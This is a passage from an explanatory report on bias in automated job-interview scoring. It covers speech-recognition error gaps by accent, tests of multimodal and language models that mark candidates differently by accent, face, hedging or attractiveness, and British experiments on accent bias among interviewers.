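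Group differences were small. In the training sample, the gaps by sex, ethnicity and age ran from d = −0.14 to 0.06, where a negative number means a lower score than men, White people or people under 40. The average was −0.01, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Other employers' candidates are a fairer test of the models, and among them the gaps by sex and ethnicity ran from −0.20 to 0.10. Most of these gaps could be due to chance. But if a gap of 0.20 is real, and an employer passes a fifth of the favoured group, the adverse impact ratio is about 0.74.

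HireVue also lacked applicants' self-reported sex, ethnicity and age for the training sample, so it used other software to guess them from video stills. In an earlier test, the software guessed ethnicity correctly 87% of the time. Wrong guesses put people in the wrong groups, which usually makes a real gap between the groups look smaller.

The study has no figures for accent, and its comparison of White and Hispanic applicants doesn't supply them, because many Hispanic applicants in the United States speak with a standard accent and some White applicants don't. If most of the Hispanic applicants had a standard accent, the group's average could hide a penalty for those who didn't. The raters could also see and hear everyone they marked, so any preference they had could reach the software through differences in how people phrase their answers. The raters' training and the written scale probably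 limited this.

In *How to make a great first impression at a job interview* (2025), Zuloaga wrote that HireVue removes "first impression" bias by turning recorded interviews into validated assessments. In the word-based models, a candidate's face no longer affects the score directly. But the validation study doesn't rule out that first impressions affected the ratings the models learned from.

### Glasses, a headscarf and answers in German

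Journalists have tested some products by changing one thing at a time, as in a matched-guise experiment. In *Objective or Biased* (2021), reporters at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the Munich company Retorio that produced a personality profile from a short video. When an actress gave the same answers each time, her profile changed if she wore glasses or a headscarf. A picture or a bookshelf in the background also changed the results. Retorio replied that interviewers take appearance into account too, which is true but a weak defence of the software.

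The bookshelf result is plausible given how such software is built. Retorio had trained its system on people's impressions of strangers in videos, which are similar to the ChaLearn data, and the winning ChaLearn model used the background as an input. If raters think people with books behind them are more conscientious, a model that takes the background as input can learn the same association.

One actress can show that a product reacts to appearance, which is enough to refute a claim that it doesn't. Even for this, the testers need several recordings of each look, because nobody delivers an answer exactly the same way twice. Two ChaLearn clips from the same video, for example, had interview scores of 0.67 and 0.46. If the score differs as much between two recordings without glasses as between recordings with and without them, the glasses may not be the cause. Editing a bookshelf into an existing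 recording avoids the problem, since the performance stays the same.

A test with one person can't show how the software treats people who wear headscarves in general. Suppose a headscarf lowers scores by 2 points on average, but the effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10. About 42% of women would score higher with the scarf than without it, so a test with one woman could easily show the opposite of the average effect. With 100 women, each recorded both ways, the average would be accurate to within about 2 points, just enough to detect a 2-point effect.

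The reporters Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann ran a cruder test of two products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, for *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), in MIT Technology Review. Schellmann applied for a made-up office job through both and read out a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics instead of answering the questions in English. Curious Thing, which interviewed candidates by phone, gave her 6 out of 9 for her English, compared with 8.5 when she had answered in English. MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job.

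These scores show that both products would score speech they couldn't interpret, without alerting the employer. A single test is more persuasive here than in the headscarf case, because reasonable variation between speakers couldn't justify a good mark in English for someone speaking German. The scores aren't evidence of an accent penalty, since if anything they were too high, and the tests didn't measure how either product would score a fluent English speaker with a German accent.

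Curious Thing has moved into telephone assistants for businesses and Retorio into coaching for sales staff, so both companies' products have probably changed a good deal since 2021. MyInterview's transcript had turned the German into unrelated English words, and a psychologist at the company said at the time that the software had inferred the speaker's personality from her intonation instead. Intonation is part of an accent, so a system that scores it can mark a candidate down for an accent even when the content of the answer doesn't affect the score.

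## What happens when speech recognition mishears the candidate?

A candidate's accent can affect even a score based only on a transcript, because speech recognition makes more errors with some accents than with others. In the most direct study of job interviews, though, these errors made little difference to the average scores of different groups. They could lower an individual candidate's score by much more, depending on which words the software gets wrong.

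### Counting the errors

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the software's transcript with one that a careful person made from the same recording. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the speaker said.

Suppose Ana, the candidate who dealt with an angry customer, says, "The customer was angry, so I calmed her down and did not offer a refund until I checked the order." The software transcribes this 20-word sentence as "The customer was angry, so I called her down and did offer a refund until I checked the the order." It replaced "calmed" with "called", left out "not" and added a second "the". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 20 = 0.15, or 15 errors per 100 words.

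The extra "the" doesn't obscure what Ana meant, but the missing "not" makes her sound like someone who offers refunds before checking the order. Each error adds 0.05 to the rate. A transcript with three extra "the"s and no other errors would also have a rate of 0.15, so the rate alone can't show how badly the errors distort an answer.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using short clips matched by length and by the speaker's age and sex. They first removed words such as "um" and treated "gonna" as "going to", since the systems handle these differently.

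The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23. The systems averaged more than 50 errors per 100 words, which would make most answers useless, in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The Black speakers used African American Vernacular English to varying degrees, and either the dialect's grammar or its pronunciation could have caused the software's errors. To find out which, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both happened to say. The systems still made about twice as many errors with the Black speakers, roughly 19 per 100 words against 10. Since the words were identical, the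 difference must come from how the speech sounded.

Differences in the recordings could explain part of the gap in error rates. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, and the interviews in one eastern town were recorded on cassette tape. But in Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of the dialect, error rates were close to those of the white Californians. This suggests that pronunciation contributed to the gap. Koenecke and colleagues think the developers had trained the systems on too little speech from Black Americans.

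### Have the gaps closed?

Those systems are long out of date, and average accuracy has risen a great deal since. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the gaps had closed too. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the systems transcribed least accurately.

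Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 errors per 100 words for Irish speakers compared with southern British speakers to 26 for Vietnamese speakers compared with American speakers when reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of them, even the system that did best with Vietnamese accents made 10 more errors per 100 words with them than with American accents. In the other, which covered British and Irish accents, the gap narrowed, then widened again with the last few releases and ended near its average for the whole period.

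Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. The developers' technical reports describe 61 tests of accuracy in English, only 12 of which accounted for accents. A developer who always tests on standard American speech will notice if a new system handles it badly, but may miss a problem with Vietnamese or Ugandan accents. In one set of recordings, a Meta system made 65 more errors per 100 words than an earlier OpenAI system when transcribing speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

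These results somewhat overstate the problem an employer faces. They describe the worst accent in each set, and the averages include some weak systems that nobody has to use. Sixteen systems are also too few to detect a modest improvement. *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) compares better and worse systems on the same task. The table shows errors per 100 words for three versions of OpenAI's Whisper, from smallest to largest, when transcribing people reading a standard paragraph aloud.

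| Version of Whisper | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Roll and Graham emphasise the ratio and conclude that better systems treat non-native speakers relatively worse. The difference matters more for interview scoring, because missing words damage an answer regardless of how few are missing from someone else's. Measured by the difference, an employer that replaced the smallest version with the largest would cut the disadvantage by more than half.

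*Automatic speech recognition for non-native English* (McGuire, 2025) found that the best two of five systems made about 5 errors per 100 words when non-native speakers read aloud, which is close to human accuracy.

However, speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview answer. On recordings that learners of English made on an online practice platform, the best system Roll and Graham tested made about 13 errors per 100 words. Error rates also vary by accent. One of the more accurate systems made about 10 errors per 100 words with people whose first language uses tone to distinguish words, as Mandarin and Vietnamese do, but about 5.5 with people whose first language uses stress, as English does.

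The gaps have therefore narrowed but not closed in the best systems under good conditions, and a newer system isn't always better for a given accent. The newest system in these studies dates from November 2025, so today's best may do better.

### How much of the gap reaches the score?

In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (November 2025), Koenecke points out that many of the largest American companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, replied that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills. His reply doesn't address transcription errors, because software that looks only for job-related skills can still miss some of them in a faulty transcript.

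In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) tested how speech recognition errors affect automated interview scores. They used two collections of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, and obtained five versions of the transcripts, one from human transcribers and four from speech recognition software. They then trained and tested scoring models on the different versions.

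The researchers compared people who spoke English as a second language with those who didn't, people of colour with white people, and men with women. The commercial services were significantly more accurate for one group than the other in nearly all comparisons, though the size of the gap varied by service.

But Hickman and colleagues found no meaningful bias in the models' scores from these transcription errors. They checked whether the average difference between groups was larger or smaller in the models' scores than in the human ratings, and whether the models agreed with the human ratings better for some groups than for others.

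Speech recognition errors can have little effect on scores because people repeat themselves. Suppose a model looks for ten useful actions in an answer, and the average candidate describes six of them, with a standard deviation of two. If the software garbles 5% of the descriptions from standard-accent candidates and 15% of those from accented candidates, the model finds an average of 5.7 actions for the first group and 5.1 for the second, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. If everyone mentions each action twice, the model misses an action only when the software garbles both mentions. This happens 0.25% of the time for standard-accent candidates and 2.25% of the time for accented ones, so the gap falls to 0.06 standard deviations.

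The calculation assumes that the software's errors are random. If it transcribes Ana's "calmed" as "called" every time, repeating the word won't help her. She would need to describe the same thing in different words, and a candidate with a short answer or a small English vocabulary has less chance to do that.

Training on faulty transcripts may also have helped, because a model can learn from them to give little weight to words that speech recognition often garbles. An employer that trains its model on accurate transcripts, or later switches speech recognition services, can't count on the same protection.

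A general-purpose language model that scores transcripts without such training might do better or worse. It could probably use the context to correct "called her down" to "calmed her down", but it has no sure way to detect a missing "not". In the comparison of Indian interview transcripts with British and Irish ones, speech recognition produced the transcripts, so its errors could partly explain why language models gave the Indian ones lower scores.

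Hickman and colleagues' result also concerns what transcription errors add to the human ratings. If the raters marked down people with accents, a model could reproduce that penalty in full and still pass both checks. If the software garbles one answer in fifty, a large group's average score hardly changes, but the affected candidates may lose the job. One deaf applicant in the United States has brought a complaint over an automated interview, partly because of speech recognition errors.

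### Amazon's spoken answers

Liu, McNeney and five colleagues, who all worked at Amazon, studied people in real jobs in *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*. They asked recently hired engineers, product managers and other professionals at a large technology company to record answers to five workplace scenarios, as if they were applying for a job. The answers averaged 43 seconds. At least five people with training in workplace psychology listened to each participant's answers and rated skills such as active listening and decision making.

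Amazon's speech recognition service then transcribed the recordings. The researchers trained a language model to predict the average marks from the text alone, so that it couldn't use accents directly. For people who weren't in the training data, the model's scores for individual skills had correlations of 0.66 to 0.74 with the human marks.

To check the software's transcripts, professional transcribers wrote out 1,200 minutes of the recordings and noted each speaker's accent. The software made 11 errors per 100 words with American accents, 18 with Indian accents and 21 with Chinese accents. The error rate for Chinese accents was almost twice the rate for American accents, though Liu and colleagues describe the differences as small.

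The table shows how far Asian participants' scores fell below White participants' scores, in standard deviations. It separates those who had spent most of their lives in English-speaking countries from those who hadn't.

| Asian participants who had lived mostly in | Human marks | Automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Other countries | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The gap grew only for people from countries where English is not the main language, whom speech recognition is also most likely to mishear. We would expect this if transcription errors were lowering their scores. But for all Asian participants, the average gap in marks fell slightly, from 0.20 points to 0.18. Measured in standard deviations, it grew from 0.43 to 0.50, because the automated scores were less spread out than the human marks. So the errors probably took few extra marks off Asian participants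 as a group.

An employer that selects by rank would still pass fewer Asian candidates from non-English-speaking countries. If it passed 20% of White candidates, it would pass about 8% of this group using the human ratings and about 6% using the automated scores.

Most of that disadvantage was already in the human marks. Some of it may reflect real differences in the answers, and some may be an accent penalty, because the raters heard every recording. Their training covered how to avoid bias, but the study didn't test whether the training had worked. (It also found a gap in women's favour, which was almost the same in the human marks and the automated scores.)

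Liu and colleagues compared the automated scores with managers' ratings of the participants' work and found no significant sign that the scores underrated any group. This is only weakly reassuring, because the comparison between Asian and White staff had just a 41% chance of detecting a small effect, and managers may share the raters' preferences. About 70% of the participants had also supplied training data for the model, so its scores for them probably follow the human marks more closely than its scores for new candidates would. The table may therefore understate what the software adds.

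Amazon has an interest in these results because it sells the speech recognition service. Hickman, who led the study of mock interviews, is now an Amazon Scholar with the company's hiring science group, according to Virginia Tech's *Louis Hickman*. Both studies found that transcription errors have a small effect on average scores, but researchers without ties to employers should repeat them, preferably with real applicants.

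### When a person reads the transcript

A scoring model trained on thousands of transcripts can learn to discount common transcription errors, but a recruiter may take them for the candidate's own mistakes. In the subtitle experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, viewers who saw faulty subtitles thought the speaker had spoken less clearly and knew less about his subject. The experiment didn't show whether viewers blamed the speaker for the errors or just found the talk harder to follow.

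The speaker's rating dropped by 0.45 points with about 31 errors per 100 words. If the drop is proportional to the number of errors, the 10 extra errors per 100 words that Amazon's software made with Chinese accents would lower a speaker's rating by about 0.15 points. The true drop could well be smaller, because viewers may not notice a few scattered errors, or larger for a recruiter who reads the transcript without playing the recording.

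An earlier experiment by Seoyoung Kim and colleagues (2024) found that subtitle errors did not affect viewers' opinions of the speaker or the content. Kadoma and colleagues think this is because the earlier experiment compared different speakers, whose faces and gestures also differed, while theirs changed only the voice and the subtitles. Their explanation is reasonable, but with one experiment finding an effect and one finding none, the effect needs more testing.

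Kim and colleagues also found that viewers considered subtitles of the same quality more helpful when the speaker had a non-standard accent. If recruiters do the same, they will rely on the transcript most for the candidates whose words the software is most likely to get wrong.

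## Do AI models that hear and see the candidate judge accent and face?

Multimodal models can score a candidate differently because of an accent or a face, even when the words are identical. The size of the effect varies a lot between models and tasks. In one set of tests, accents made less difference when the models reviewed a job candidate than in any of the other tasks.

Nobody trained these models on interviewers' ratings, so any preference for one accent or face comes from their general training or the wording of the employer's prompt.

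### One script, five accents

The most direct test is *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study presented in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The researchers gave four models the same scripts read in five accents, first by synthetic voices and then by 52 human speakers. The models scored delivery and content from 1 to 7. American and British voices got the highest scores and Chinese and Nigerian voices the lowest, although the models transcribed the speech accurately.

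The models transcribed the recordings accurately, so mishearing is unlikely to explain why a model would give the same script a lower mark for content. It remains possible, because transcribing a recording and scoring it are separate requests, and a model might process the words less accurately when it scores.

Delivery is harder to judge because some speakers may really be clearer than others. But a model's delivery rating doesn't measure how well callers would understand the speaker. The models may also have learned to associate good delivery with sounding like a native speaker, as in some language tests.

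The ranking resembles that of the American managers in Timming's experiment, who also preferred American and British accents to Chinese ones for customer-facing work. The low scores for Nigerian voices are harder to explain as a penalty for people learning English, since English is Nigeria's official language and many Nigerians grow up speaking it.

Cohen's d can mislead as a way to compare the models' accent penalty with that of human raters, for whom d is about 0.46. A model is a single rater and may give almost the same mark every time. The standard deviation is then tiny, and even a trivial gap produces a huge d.

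Suppose a model gives a script an average of 5.6 when it is read in an American accent and 5.3 when it is read in a Nigerian one, and its scores for each version have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then d is 3, far larger than anything in the human experiments. But if the scores of real candidates, whose answers vary in quality, have a standard deviation of 0.9, the same 0.3-point gap gives a d of 0.33. An employer that passes 20% of the American-accented candidates would then pass about 12% of equally good Nigerian-accented ones. For a fair comparison with interviewers, people and models would have to rate the same recordings, including good and bad answers.

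### Why accents seemed to matter least for job candidates

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that accept sound and found much less accent bias in hiring than in other tasks. They played each model recordings of people reading a fixed text and asked it to do one of five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or writing a story. For the hiring task, the prompt told the model to act as a senior HR manager and write a short assessment of the candidate's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and pay level.

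A second language model sorted the answers into categories, such as "entry-level" or "standard market rate" for pay. A person checked 2,280 of these classifications and agreed with 97%. The researchers then compared how often speakers with different first languages got each answer. Their bias score is 0 if every group gets the same mix of answers and 100 if no two groups ever get the same answer.

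They used two collections of recordings. In one, 406 people whose first language was Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean or Russian each read the same paragraph in English. In the other, 24 people from a partly different set of backgrounds each read the same 400 sentences. The table shows the average accent bias score across the 12 models. The accents and texts differ, so the columns can't be compared directly, but the hiring task comes last in both.

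| Task | 406 speakers | 24 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Profile a customer in a luxury shop | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Cast an actor | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Review a job candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Lin and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as proof of fairness, because most models in the hiring task gave nearly everyone middling competence ratings and average pay. Giving everyone the same mark avoids discrimination but doesn't help an employer choose among candidates.

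Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a good example. With the 406 speakers, its score in the hiring task was exactly zero, while in the hobbies task it had the highest score of all 12 models. So it could pick up on accents, but in the hiring task it gave everyone much the same review. (Even a score of zero allows a few exceptions, because the researchers ignored any answer that appeared fewer than ten times.)

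The recordings may explain why the reviews were so bland. The 406 people read a paragraph about calling a woman named Stella and having her bring snow peas, cheese and a toy frog from the shop, which the prompt described as an interview response. A model assessing professional competence from a shopping list has little reason to call the speaker a novice or an expert. Real answers would give it more reason to use the whole scale, and accent would have more opportunity to affect the result.

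A bigger problem for measuring the accent penalty is that nobody in the two collections spoke with a standard accent. The score only compares groups such as Spanish, Korean and Russian speakers with one another, so it would still be zero if a model took a full point off every speaker. The University of Washington study included American and British voices, and these ranked highest. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to.

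Even a small bias score can reflect a difference that matters to candidates. If a model recommends the lowest pay level to one of six groups 7 percentage points more often than to the other five, the bias score for pay is only about 2.3. But scores this low can easily arise by chance. In the hiring task, only one of the 12 models showed a statistically significant difference with the 406 speakers, while seven did with the 24 speakers, who each supplied far more speech.

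At the other end of the scale, the study's highest score was 46, for one model's hobby suggestions to men and women. By the study's formula, a score of 46 for two groups means that 54% of the suggestions overlap, although Lin and colleagues describe the two sets as barely overlapping. The difference is still large, given that the men and women said exactly the same thing.

The tests on men and women used recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 sentences. One model, DeSTA, often wrote stories in which women were nurses or waitresses and men were mechanics or musicians. Differences were again smallest in the hiring task, with an average score of 1.9, but they were significant for five of the 12 models, including DeSTA.

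### Rating one voice at a time

Marks out of five can hide a difference that appears when a judge has to choose between two cases. *The Voice Behind the Words* examined the advice three speech models gave to people with six accents. When a language model judged each reply by itself, it gave most of them a 3, and accent had no significant overall effect on the marks. When it compared two replies directly, those to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time and lost to the replies for every other accent.

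The average also hid differences between the models. LFM2-Audio's replies to speakers with a southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its replies to Eastern European speakers. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies overall, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was only 0.14 points.

The models' replies were polite to everyone, and the judge called a tie in 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness. The replies differed in how useful they were, so an employer who checked a few of a model's comments for prejudice would probably see nothing wrong.

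These marks rate the models' advice, not job candidates, so they can't show that Eastern European candidates would get lower interview scores. But the problem with coarse marks applies to interviews too. Suppose a model gives 12 of 100 standard-accent candidates a 4, but only 6 of 100 equally good candidates with another accent, and everyone else gets a 3. The average marks are 3.12 and 3.06, which are almost identical. If the employer invites only people with a 4, the adverse impact ratio is 0.5.

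### When the accent is in the words

A model given only a transcript can still react to signs of where a candidate comes from. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* tested this by removing articles such as "the" and "a" from written answers, since many native speakers of Korean and Slavic languages leave them out when they speak English. The paper calls this an accent, but it is a difference in grammar, so it would still appear in an accurate transcript.

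The researchers gave seven language models answers to questions from software engineering interviews. For each simulated interview, they drew ten questions at random from a set of 100, and the model marked each answer from 1 to 5. They ran 20 interviews with each kind of answer.

Four of the seven models treated the two versions significantly differently. The evidence was strongest for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two Llama models tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.054, so it can hardly be called unbiased. The other two models were small, and their scores may have varied too much to reveal a modest bias.

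The study reports only p-values for this test. A p-value indicates how easily chance could have produced a difference, not how large the difference was. Llama 3.3 70B might have taken off a whole point for missing articles, or a tenth of a point very consistently. So "about half the models showed no significant bias" is accurate, but it doesn't show how much a candidate would lose with the other half.

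The same researchers do report the size of the effect for another habit of speech, hedging with phrases such as "I think" or "I try to". All seven models scored hedged answers lower, averaging 2.61, compared with 3.28 for confident ones. The paper describes this as 25.6% lower, but by these averages hedged answers scored about 20% lower, and confident answers about a quarter higher. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 1.3 points on a five-point scale.

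Differences in content may justify some of that gap. In one of the published examples, the confident candidate says they use task management tools, while the hedging candidate only mentions priorities and deadlines, so the confident answer is slightly more informative. Other pairs are closer to identical, and such small differences in content seem unlikely to account for a gap of 1.3 points. If people from some countries are taught to speak modestly about themselves, a model that marks down hedging would lower their scores whatever their accent.

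This may help explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored Indian interview transcripts lower than British and Irish ones on all four qualities in the study by Rao and colleagues. They did so even though the prompt told them not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background.

One of those qualities was "positive impression", which Rao and colleagues define as the lasting impact a candidate makes, influenced by non-verbal behaviour. A transcript doesn't record smiles or eye contact, so the models had to infer this quality from the wording. They could easily have used vocabulary and sentence length as substitutes, and both were closely related to the scores.

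The transcripts also came from Whisper's base model, the second smallest of its original versions, so they probably contained more errors than a larger version's would have. The two groups' answers and backgrounds differed too, so the study gives a reason to test transcript scoring on matched answers but doesn't measure how biased that scoring is.

### A native voice with a Korean face

Adding a picture creates another possible source of bias. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models for reverse linguistic stereotyping, which means hearing an accent because of the speaker's face.

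They wrote 240 short work scenarios, each with an English and a Korean script, and had voice software read them in a standard American or standard Seoul accent. Each clip lasted about 20 to 30 seconds. The scenarios covered jobs in fields such as law, finance, technology, medicine, hospitality and care. An image generator produced 12 faces. Four looked Korean, four White and four Black, with two men and two women in each group. Everyone wore the same grey polo shirt against the same plain background.

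The researchers then paired each recording with different faces. In one task, the models rated the speaker from 0 to 100 on qualities such as expertise, trustworthiness and warmth. In the other, they rated how native the speech sounded, on a scale that included a "near-native" level for a slight accent that doesn't interfere with understanding. Every voice was native, so any rating below the top level was a mistake.

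In English, most of the commercial models rated the same speech as less native when it came with a Korean face. Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its fluency rating by an average of 0.87 on a four-point scale. If each lowered rating dropped by one point, it marked down about 87 of every 100 clips. This result is much clearer than those from experiments with people, only some of which found the effect.

Warmth scores often fell most for White speakers, so the models did not simply prefer White faces. In Korean, the models raised competence scores above the baseline for every face, and most for White and Black speakers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the surprise people feel when a foreigner speaks their language fluently, which can earn the speaker extra credit. A Korean candidate could then lose marks for communication in an English interview, while a White candidate could gain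 marks for ordinary fluency in a Korean one.

These results are strong evidence that a face can change a model's judgement of speech, but weaker evidence about the size of the change for real candidates, because each ethnic group had only four faces. Hundreds of scripts make the average for those four faces very precise, but they don't show how the models would treat other faces. Two faces that happened to look unusually stern or young could affect the whole group's result.

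The faces were also generated pictures, while a candidate in a video interview moves their lips in time with the words. In one of the experiments on people, the effect of an Asian face nearly disappeared when video with moving lips replaced photographs. It matters whether the same happens with models, since employers would give them video.

A candidate's face can affect the transcript as well as the judgement. Nachesa and colleagues (2026) found that changing the face shifted the word error rate by up to 4.05 percentage points, or about four errors per 100 words. For comparison, Amazon's speech recognition made about ten more errors per 100 words with Chinese accents than with American ones.

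This goes further than what psychologists have found in people, where a face seems to change how listeners interpret speech but not what they hear. It also means a system can treat candidates differently because of their faces even if its final score uses only the words. An employer can avoid this problem by transcribing only the audio, as ordinary speech recognition does.

### Do models prefer attractive people?

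Kim and colleagues tried to make all their faces equally attractive, so their study of race can't show whether attractiveness affects a model's judgements. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) is a more relevant test. Aditya Gulati and colleagues took pictures of 462 people, made a copy of each with the kind of beauty filter people apply to selfies, and asked seven openly available models to make judgements about the people in 91 scenarios.

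Attractiveness affected the models' decisions in about 86% of the scenarios on average. The models were also more likely to attribute good qualities, such as intelligence or confidence, to attractive people. Comparing the same person with and without a filter is sensible because different people vary in many other ways. But filters can make someone look younger or change their complexion, so the models may have reacted to more than beauty.

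The share of scenarios affected doesn't measure how strong the preference is. Given enough pictures, a model that chose the attractive person 52% of the time in every scenario could count as biased in all of them, and so could one that always did. The 86% therefore can't be compared with the third of a standard deviation that attractive candidates gain from human raters.

The test did not use interviews. The models had only a face and a question about the person, with no answers to weigh, much like the strangers who rated the ChaLearn clips. Looks might have little influence on a model that also has several minutes of good or bad answers to judge. But human raters with plenty of job-relevant information were as biased as those with little, so it isn't safe to assume that a model's preference disappears once the candidate starts talking. A matched-guise experiment with recorded interview answers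 could test this.

### From test models to hiring products

Most of the identifiable models in these studies are no longer current. Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Gemini 2.5 models with newer ones, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the models that Lin and colleagues tested were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best current models are much more capable.

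More capable models aren't reliably less biased. Among the models that scored written answers, the evidence of accent bias was strongest for the largest Llama. A model that understands speech better will make fewer mistakes about what candidates said, but it may also be better at recognising where they come from. Newer models need their own tests, and so do older ones that a hiring company keeps using because its customers expect scores to stay comparable from month to month.

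Synthetic voices also make the results less certain, because the software may exaggerate one accent, soften another, or make some voices sound more natural than others. A model might then penalise a poor imitation of a Nigerian accent more than a real one. Studies can guard against this by including human speakers, as the University of Washington researchers did.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic voices are an acceptable substitute for real ones. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), voices cloned from three real speakers produced a pattern of bias that closely matched the one from synthetic voices. But three speakers is a very small sample, and cloned voices are also made by software. The models in that study were fairly robust to changes in speaker, but they were answering questions, not rating the speaker, so the results are weak evidence of how they would score an interview.

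The wording of the prompt may matter at least as much as the voice. Lin and colleagues asked the model for an opinion on "cultural fit", with options running from "abrasive/difficult" to "charismatic culture add", and gave it no job description or sample answers. A careless employer might use an even vaguer prompt, while a careful one would ask about a particular skill and describe what good and bad answers contain. That added detail should reduce the effect of accent, as it does with human interviewers, but tests with vague prompts can't show by how much.

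Besides prompting a model, the developers of a hiring product might train it further on their own interviewers' ratings, combine several scores, or adjust the results to reduce differences between groups. Training on those ratings could add the interviewers' accent penalty to whatever bias the model already had.

Other systems, such as HireVue's word-based models, never receive a voice or a face, so tests on spoken accents and faces don't apply directly to them, though tests on missing articles and hedging might. All of these tests are relevant to a product that sends the whole recording to a multimodal model, but none measured the accent penalty or attractiveness bias in that product's scores.

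## What reduces the bias in interviewers and in scoring systems?

Under some conditions, interviewers can judge an answer without being swayed by the speaker's accent, and a short reminder beforehand may help. Developers can also reduce the bias in a scoring system. However, most technical remedies block only one of the ways it gets in, and the strongest ones make the scores less accurate.

### Five accents and a job in a law firm

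*Accent Bias in Britain* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to measure accent bias and then reduce it. It began with a survey in which 827 people rated 38 accents by name alone. The ranking for prestige had hardly changed in 50 years. Birmingham came last, and Indian, Afro-Caribbean, Liverpool and Cockney accents were in the bottom ten.

They then played mock interview answers to 1,062 members of the public, who rated the speakers for a job in a law firm. Ten young men, two for each of five accents, had recorded the answers, which were about 20 seconds long and in standard grammar. The accents were received pronunciation, General Northern English, Urban West Yorkshire English, Estuary English and Multicultural London English. The last two are working-class accents of south-east England, and Multicultural London English developed among young people of different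 ethnicities in East London.

Marks differed much less between accents than when people rated the accents by name. Listeners over 40 gave the two south-eastern accents significantly lower marks than the others, but younger listeners made no significant distinction. Answers that showed legal knowledge earned higher marks in every accent, though older listeners in the South still marked the south-eastern accents down. *Accent bias and perceptions of professional competence in England* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern for the 848 listeners in England.

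The bias may not disappear as older interviewers retire. An earlier survey had found the same age difference, so Levon and colleagues think people adopt these attitudes as they get older and enter the workforce.

### Lawyers who listened to the answer

For the next experiment, the researchers recruited 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters with hiring experience. The researchers wrote a good and a slightly worse answer to each of ten questions, such as one on the difference between contract and tort, and all ten men recorded both versions. If accent mattered more than content, a worse answer in received pronunciation could have been rated above a good one in Multicultural London English.

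The lawyers gave the good answers higher marks regardless of accent, and their marks closely matched those other legal professionals had given to written versions of the same answers.

This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis from Freie Universität Berlin, which found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than anyone else. Chance could explain a little of the conflict. Each lawyer heard each accent only twice, so the margin of error on the difference between two accents is roughly 0.25 standard deviations. The experiment would probably have detected the average accent penalty of 0.46 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.2.

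The task is a more likely explanation. In most matched-guise experiments every candidate gives the same answer, so the accent may be the most noticeable difference between them. The lawyers had real differences in quality to find and were asked to find them. Such a task may not reduce appearance bias, since extra job-relevant information didn't reduce it in the experiments that Hosoda and colleagues pooled.

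The lawyers were also unusual raters. They worked for leading firms, and Levon and colleagues think diversity training there had made them more careful. The lawyers may also have guessed that someone was testing their fairness. All the accents were British, whereas many experiments in the meta-analyses used foreign ones.

An average can also hide a few harsh interviewers. Accent Bias in Britain's *Results* notes that the lowest marks for good answers went to speakers of the two south-eastern accents. Most candidates meet one or two interviewers, not 61, so a candidate who meets a harsh one doesn't benefit from the others' fairness.

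### A reminder before the interview

The project's last experiment tested ways of reducing the bias. The researchers asked 480 members of the public to rate three candidates for a law firm, who spoke received pronunciation, Estuary English and Multicultural London English. One group got no special instructions. Each of the other five got one of these:

- a warning that accent bias exists
- a request to commit to ignoring the accent
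- a request to commit to objective criteria
- notice that they would have to justify their decisions
- a message about the benefits of diversity

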